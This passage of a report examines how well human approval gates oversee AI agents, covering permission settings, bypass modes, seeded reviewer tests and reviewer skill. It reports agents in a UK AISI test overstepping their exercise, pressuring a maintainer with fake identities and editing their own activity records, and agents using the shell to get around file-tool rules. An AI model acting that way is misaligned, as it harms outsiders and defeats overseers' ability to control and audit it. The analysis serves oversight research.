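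Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because people had stopped to confirm work that was still correct.

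Participants in the study didn't try confirming every step or stopping at arbitrary intervals. In separate simulations, the calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best randomly placed one. The simulated agent's speed and error rates were fixed in advance, so the time saved in practice will depend on how well developers can estimate them.

The model also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check. In the first study, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the error had started. If a user wrongly confirms a step, the model treats all the work up to that point as correct, and a later search would begin in the wrong place.

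The model accounts only for time, so it can't be used to decide when an agent should ask before a dangerous action. Its checkpoints come after the agent has completed some steps, when an image can still be fixed but a sent email can't be recalled. The model also places fewer checks as agents improve. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it placed a check after nearly every step when each had a 70% chance of success, but only one at the end when each had a 99% chance. At 99%, about 15% of runs would reach that final check with an error (1 − 0.99¹⁶), which may be acceptable for a picture but not for a series of payments.

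Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the model to financial and other losses, and studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. Their participants also wanted more checks on important work such as planning a trip and fewer on trivial work such as adding groceries to a cart, although agents often got the groceries wrong. A pipeline could use the calculated schedule for work it can redo and still require approval immediately before a payment or deletion.

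## Actions that never reach a reviewer

An approval gate can stop only the actions that pass through it. If a share s of an agent's harmful actions reaches the reviewer, and the reviewer stops a share r of those, the overall catch rate is s × r. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful actions they see stops 60% of all harmful actions if every one reaches them, but only 15% if a quarter do. Better displays and more alert reviewers can raise r, but s depends mostly on settings that people chose before the agent started work.

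### Permissions granted once

A standing permission lets an agent repeat a type of action without asking again. Many products offer one next to the "approve" button. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces an example from Codex in which a user asked the agent to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that rewrites files in place. A user who accepts that option has reviewed one harmless edit but allowed the agent to rewrite other files with the same command.

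AWS points out that permissions granted in advance move human judgement from the time of each action to the time of the grant. It advises companies to tie each grant to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource, and to make grants easy to inspect and revoke. High-risk operations should be ineligible for these grants or need confirming again at intervals. AWS warns against wildcard grants, which cover every future operation of a type, because they effectively remove human oversight of those operations.

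Users often grant broad permissions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the proportion of all active users with a very broad rule could be either 48% or about 24%.

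It also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In that figure, someone who once silenced prompts for a command that lists files counts the same as someone who always works without prompts. The figure for sessions is easier to interpret. Bypass mode was on at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, so nobody approved individual actions in them unless the user changed the setting. A few heavy users could account for many of these sessions, so the share of users who work this way may not be 25%.

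These figures are from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Some products exempt whole categories of action from the start. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let their built-in tools change any file in the project folder without asking, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. This is convenient because editing those files is usually the agent's job. But the folder can also hold passwords and unsaved work. The paper includes reports of agents overwriting credential files and discarding uncommitted changes.

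Limiting what "always allow" covers may preserve some of its convenience. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system in which "always allow" applies only within a boundary, such as one project folder. The 16 participants chose these limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in the comparison system.

In Yan's experiment, one group of participants set a rule for each kind of consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting, before the simulated day began. Salerno and colleagues, summarising the results, say these rules blocked less overreach than either approval of every action or automated review. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make the decisions during the day, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The problem was therefore mainly a low r in the formula above.

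### Whether prompts drive people to switch review off

Several sources say users grant broad permissions because they face so many prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes went straight to bypass mode, and complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, warns that relying on users to enforce permissions can lead them to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

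Users may also let actions skip review because they trust the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. The extra interruptions could mean they had learned when to pay attention. They could also result from the switch to automatic approval, because someone who reviews every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt.

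In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. Another finding was that 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, so frequent prompts don't deter everyone.

These studies can't show whether people turn prompts off because they are annoyed or because they trust the agent, since the people who see the most prompts also gain the most experience with it. An experiment could distinguish these causes by randomly varying how often the agent asks and counting how many people turn the prompts off. Asking less often could keep more people reviewing the remaining requests if annoyance is the main cause, but it would mostly reduce review if trust is.

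### Absent reviewers and hidden effects

Some agents run when no reviewer is available. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews the finished code changes in the morning. An agent that had to wait for approval at every step would get little done overnight. The morning review can still keep bad code out of the product, but it comes too late to stop the agent from sending, deleting or downloading something before then.

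A reviewer can also see an action without seeing its effects, as with the "make" command in Wu and colleagues' example. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a similar case, in which a routine build command runs a malicious package that reads the user's private login key and changes their command-line settings.

A gate on one tool also fails if the agent can get the same result another way. In 77 of the paper's 290 reports, agents could use the shell to get around rules that applied only to built-in tools, such as by printing a file that the file-reading tool was not allowed to open. This gap is harder to see when agents delegate work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said it was impossible to tell what the sub-agents were doing or what instructions they were using.

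### A harmful change that an outsider refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a serious gap of this kind in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a simulated hacking challenge. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the model makers' filters against cyber misuse. It had no live monitoring designed to catch agents acting outside the exercise.

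Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public open-source software project and used invented identities to press one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

The behaviour started on 25 July. AISI learned of it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agent had contacted outsiders.

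The refusal is evidence that human review can work under good conditions. The maintainer controlled an approval gate, since a proposed change enters such a project only if somebody accepts it. Maintainers usually know their own code and have no interest in finishing a stranger's task. They can also leave a doubtful proposal unanswered without holding up their own work. A developer who has already answered dozens of prompts that day has few of these advantages.

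However, AISI had not arranged this review and had no control over its quality. It judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. One refusal is little evidence of how often maintainers would catch such a change, and another project's maintainer might have been busier or more trusting. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people, with no check before delivery, so the recipients had to recognise the danger themselves.

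The ten runs can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though agents also overstepped when the description was correct. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood they were affecting the real world.

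AISI is now introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside the exercise, and finer controls on internet access, which staff will have to justify for each evaluation. These measures put checks on AISI's side of the connection, so it doesn't have to rely on whoever receives the agent's work to catch problems.

### What people do around the gate

Developers do much of their oversight outside approval prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's 17 interviewees began overseeing the agent before it did any work. Some listed things the agent must never delete, or kept a file of standing instructions about the project. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little real control over how the agent worked.

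They also planned with the agent, split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. One developer learned to do this after an agent made inconsistent technical decisions in different parts of a project. Small tasks limit the damage from a misunderstanding and make the result easier to check.

Most of the developers never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. This is compatible with little live monitoring, since people can stop an agent when something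 looks wrong without watching it continuously.

The developers talked most about reviewing work after the agent had finished. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. They took longer to check unfamiliar code than their own, and after each correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

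To save time, developers relied on shortcuts. Some checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports can resemble the plan even when their actions don't. Others accepted code that passed its tests, the same kind of evidence that misled many of the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied. Developers also skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One developer felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but different models can make the same error.

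The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so their habits may not apply when using agents that now work for hours.

Data & Society's fieldwork shows why checking only the result can fail. Samir Passi also co-wrote this study, so the two are not fully independent. The researchers observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed, then averaged those results across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team found the error only when it examined how the agent had produced the number.

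A scientist at the laboratory described a subtler error in labels that mark whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one frame. The code runs normally and the graph still looks plausible. The scientist's usual quick check, that the left and right legs alternate, would not reveal the shift either.

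Examining the agents' process takes time, even for simple tasks. Data & Society cites a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The record was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

### What later review can repair

The laboratory could correct its fly analysis by running it again, because nobody had yet relied on the result. Post-hoc review works well for such errors and faulty code that has not been released. It can also lead to a new rule or the withdrawal of a standing permission, which may prevent the next incident.

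Other damage is permanent. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved losses that nobody could fully reverse. People are probably more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute, so these figures may exaggerate how often harm is permanent. If an agent leaks a password, a reviewer can change it to prevent further use but can't undo what someone has already done with it.

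Later review also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Among the paper's cases where this could be determined, affected users noticed the harm immediately in 83%, noticed it later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm could be much larger, since people don't report what they haven't noticed.

Reviewers also need logs and backups that the agent cannot change. When someone publicly challenged the harmful change in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent can also delete or overwrite a project's version history, which the popular tool Git keeps in an ordinary folder. Git also doesn't record files that the user has told it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones.

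Delaying the effects of an agent's actions can make later review more useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. Meanwhile, the agent can carry on working as if the changes were real. Agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to serve the task, but they remained in the holding area, where the user could still reject them.

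A user could still accept a bad change at that point, especially after a long session with many changes to read. YoloFS also can't undo the reading of a secret, so it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. It covers only files, so an email or a payment would still need its own gate.

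## Testing reviewers and keeping them able to judge

Even if every action passes through the gate, a company still needs to know how many harmful ones its reviewers stop. It can't learn this from the approval log, because the log doesn't record which requests were harmful. Claude Code's 97% approval rate had the same limitation.

Review times are only slightly more useful. A two-second review of a 200-line script shows that the reviewer didn't read it, but a longer review isn't necessarily a careful one. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the linked statement than with the full log, yet approved fewer harmful requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes in a reviewer's behavior, such as getting faster while approving just as much, disagreeing with the agent less often, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. These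 changes could mean the reviewer is paying less attention, but a reviewer would also speed up after learning the job, and would disagree less if the agent had improved.

A developer who reviews code carefully may still be careless about approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. This doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, because heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more approval prompts. But an employer can't assume that a well-informed developer reads the prompts.

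### Building a seeded test

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly, because the tester knows which items are harmful. For the employee who approves refunds at the online shop, the tester writes a plausible harmful request, such as an €80 refund for a kettle that a colleague has already refunded by phone. The tester also writes a harmless look-alike, such as a second €80 refund for a customer who bought two kettles and received both broken. Without look-alikes, an employee who refused any second refund to the same customer would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues also paired each dangerous task with a similar safe one in their test of Caper, although they were testing software.

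People who know the system should agree on the right answer to a test item before it goes into use. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), a developer's account of an online approval game, describes a dispute over a request involving .zshrc, a file of personal command-line settings. The request exposes credentials if the user keeps them in that file, but carries less risk if they keep them elsewhere. A player who doesn't know where the credentials are can only guess, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the player wasn't paying attention.

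A test item must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text of the prompt. That is enough for a command that looks dangerous on its face, but not for the duplicate refund, because a careful employee would look up the order, find no earlier refund and reasonably approve the request. The shop would need to add a matching false entry to the records the employee sees, or run the test in a separate copy of the system. Once the employee answers, the software should discard the decision, keep it from the agent, and show any real request that the test displaced.

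Reviewers can know that tests take place without knowing when. The tester should spread the items across reviewers, hours and types of harm, and score both kinds of error. Suppose one reviewer stops 80% of harmful items and 8% of look-alikes, while another stops 90% and 40%. The second has the higher catch rate but is worse at telling the items apart. Psychologists measure this ability with a quantity called d′:

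d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first reviewer scores 0.84 + 1.41 = 2.25, and the second scores 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. The false alarm rate will probably be higher on look-alikes than on ordinary requests, because the tester chose the look-alikes to be confusing. The shop therefore shouldn't use the look-alike rate to predict how many genuine refunds its reviewers will refuse.

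### How much 50 items can tell

Suppose the employee stops 40 of 50 harmful items. The measured catch rate is 80%, but another 50 items might give a different result. If p is the measured rate and n the number of items, a standard formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) is:

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

| Harmful items stopped | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
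| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

Fifty items are enough to distinguish this employee from Anthropic's testers, but not from a slightly weaker colleague. If a colleague stopped 34 of 50, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the two were equally good. If the 50 items cover five types of harm, each type has only ten, so the first row of the table applies. A company can pool results across a team to compare types of harm or hours of the day, but the interval should then be wider, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

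The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for test items being easier to spot than real harm, which has been a problem in airport security.

### What airports have found

Airports have used seeded tests for at least two decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), screeners learn from a message whether they have found a projected item, missed one, or raised an alarm over a bag without one, which staff then inspect. Under EU rules, screeners whose scores are too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

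Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to score a screener fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A common standard is 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for an individual.

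A score from about 100 tests reached 0.7, as long as screeners found fewer than 90% of the items on average. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has:

k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Doubling the 100 tests raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and halving them lowers it to 0.54. By the airport's standard, 50 tests would be too few to decide who needs retraining. Reviewers of agents may differ from each other more than trained screeners do, in which case fewer tests would be enough.

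The airport aimed to put a projected item in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a reviewer who handles 50 requests a day would see 100 harmful test items in about 14 working weeks. One who handles ten a day would need well over a year, so a company could probably measure only the team as a whole.

Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores reflected real ability by comparing them with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored better on projected items also did better in the covert tests, where screeners found 79% of the items overall. But they found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so their scores on projected items were too high to predict how many real items they would catch.

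Unrealistic images are a likely reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on a small purse. A test command to erase the whole disk would be equally artificial in the middle of a request to change a button's colour, and reviewers could learn to spot such tests without getting better at spotting harm.

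Test items also become less useful over time. Over the four years, average scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart, so the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved or begun to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest items once the average score approaches 90%.

Airports also hope that seeded items keep screeners alert by making threats less rare and giving regular feedback. Neither study compared screeners with and without seeded items, so the evidence supports using them to measure detection but doesn't show that they improve it. Buser and colleagues also couldn't calculate a false alarm rate, because many of the bags screeners rejected broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. An approval gate could measure false alarms by also seeding harmless actions that look unsafe.

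### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Rest restores a tired reviewer, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents over a long period also gradually weakens the skills that oversight depends on. A reviewer needs to know the subject, understand what the agent is currently doing, and be in the habit of looking for evidence. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, so when an agent does it, experienced staff get less practice and newcomers may never learn. Reviewers of a reliable agent also rarely have to step in, which leaves them least prepared for unusual cases, when they are needed most.

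There is little direct evidence on people who oversee agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's interviews found that developers relied on shortcuts, such as trusting the plan or the passing tests. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which Passi also co-wrote, adds self-reports, including a blog post that calls the approval process "stultifying" and an anonymous Reddit complaint about having to "babysit the outputs". These accounts are good evidence of shortcuts and boredom, but they don't measure whether anyone's judgement got worse.

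Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about loss of skill mainly on research into other automation and other uses of AI. They cite work that links prolonged use of automated systems to weaker analytical thinking and pattern recognition, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Writing an essay is a different task from reviewing an agent's actions, and brain connectivity doesn't measure judgement. The findings make the argument plausible, but the size of any effect at an approval gate is unknown.

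Still, a loss of skill would matter if it happened. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the better programmers fixed more of the agent's silent defects. A company could check for a decline by repeatedly testing reviewers on comparable seeded items over a year, always at the start of a shift, when they are rested. Fatigue would then be unlikely to explain falling scores.

The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The tasks do differ, but this shows only that adapting may be harder, and the reply relies partly on the same self-reports.

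The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong or lead reviewers to trust the system too much, and that no display can make up for an exhausting shift or a badly chosen reviewer. Experiments give some support to both sides. Hossain and colleagues' displays reduced harmful approvals, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display made people more confident in their mistakes.

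The third objection is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current rules require oversight anyway. A legal requirement doesn't show that oversight works, so their first point is the stronger one. They also point out that developers commonly align models by training them on human feedback, and the people who give that feedback limit its quality.

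### When approvals become training data

Developers can use approvals to train the next version of an agent or its filter, treating approved actions as acceptable. Every harmful action that a reviewer misses then enters the training data as an example of good behaviour. In the earlier hypothetical of 1,000 calls, a reviewer who stopped 13.6% of the 20 harmful ones would add about 17 harmful calls to the data as good examples.

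The errors are also systematic. Suppose an agent proposes ten obviously harmful actions and ten subtle ones, and the reviewer stops nine of the obvious ones but only one of the subtle ones. Of the ten harmful actions recorded as acceptable, nine are subtle. Training on these records rewards the agent for harm that reviewers miss, while discouraging the harm they notice. The approval rate would rise as the obvious cases disappeared, and the company could mistake this for a safer agent.

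Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training favours agents that produce them, which makes the next review even less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer reflects careful checking. The paper does not demonstrate the loop in a deployed agent.

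Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality before using them in training. A seeded test is one such measure. A developer could exclude approvals from periods when reviewers did badly on the test, or have someone re-examine a random sample of approved actions and train only on that sample. The developer would also need to keep the test items out of the training data, or each approved test item would become another bad example. For biased outputs, the check has to cover many decisions together.

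### Rest, friction and practice

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support reviewers, but they propose them without testing them on agent review.

Rotation and workload limits have the best support from other fields. A 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection of projected images fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. In the nearest evidence on agents, from Anthropic's testers, fatigue could explain only a small part of the misses, so rest alone would probably not solve most of the problem.

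The main cost is staff. At 33 seconds per decision, the median with Hossain and colleagues' linked statement, 400 requests take 11 blocks of 20 minutes. A reviewer who spent one block in four on approvals would complete six blocks in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need two people. Rotation is also harder at an approval gate than at an X-ray machine. A screener can judge the next bag without knowing about the last one, but a reviewer who takes over during an agent's task has to learn what the agent has done so far, so it would be better to change reviewers between tasks.

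Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before approving. The reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?". Recording a decision first suits a refund, since the employee can settle on an amount independently, but not a shell command, which the reviewer can't judge without seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Irritated users could switch the prompts off, so friction is safer on a few serious actions than on all of them. The better displays in Hossain and colleagues' experiment also slowed people down, but the displays added information too, so the experiment can't show whether friction works by itself.

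Regular practice without the agent is the most direct way to address the loss of skill. A company might have its refund staff handle complaints unaided for one day a month, which would give up about a twentieth of the time the agent saves. The older research on automation supports this, as does the advantage that skilled programmers had in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but neither shows how much practice is enough. A company could find out by having half its reviewers practice and comparing the two groups' scores on seeded cases some months later.

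A second reviewer helps only if the two people miss different things. Suppose each stops 40 of the same 50 seeded items, and either can refuse a request. If their misses are independent, both will miss about two items, and together they will stop 96%. If they both miss eight, they will stop 84%, compared with 80% for one person. Two people who read the same uninformative prompt are likely to be closer to the second case. Adding a second reviewer doubles the reviewing time and adds false alarms, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest it for consequential actions. A seeded test could measure the shared misses before the company pays for the second reviewer.

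### Authority to refuse, and who takes the blame

A reviewer can recognise a harmful action and still approve it because refusing would cause trouble. The TechDispatch lists the belief that operators have the authority to decide as one of the flawed assumptions about human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the agent's output, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The maintainer who refused the harmful change in the AISI incident was in roughly the position they recommend, with nothing to gain from accepting it. That is a single case, and no experiment on agent review has yet compared reviewers who can refuse freely with reviewers who are penalised for refusing. Letting reviewers refuse freely would lead to more delays and more refusals of harmless actions, which managers would have to accept without blaming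 the reviewer.

Seeded tests can weaken this freedom if employers use them badly. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected images. If an employer counted only the harmful items stopped, reviewers could most easily score well by refusing anything doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. They suggest responding to a missed test item with a break, a rotation or retraining.

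A reviewer who lacks time, information or authority may be there mainly to take the blame. The TechDispatch and Data & Society both use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the reviewer similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Data & Society would divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. Builders would have to make the agents' work easy to inspect and control. Deployers would have to give reviewers time, training, authority and expertise, and set up clear procedures for reporting failures and obtaining the relevant records. This recommendation is based on fieldwork and argument, and nobody has tested whether it raises catch rates. Following it also takes money and negotiation, since a deployer may need the builder's agreement to get those records.

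Test results can help settle who is responsible after a failure. If a company knows that its reviewers stop only one in seven dangerous commands and doesn't change the process, it has little reason to blame the employee who approves the next dangerous command.
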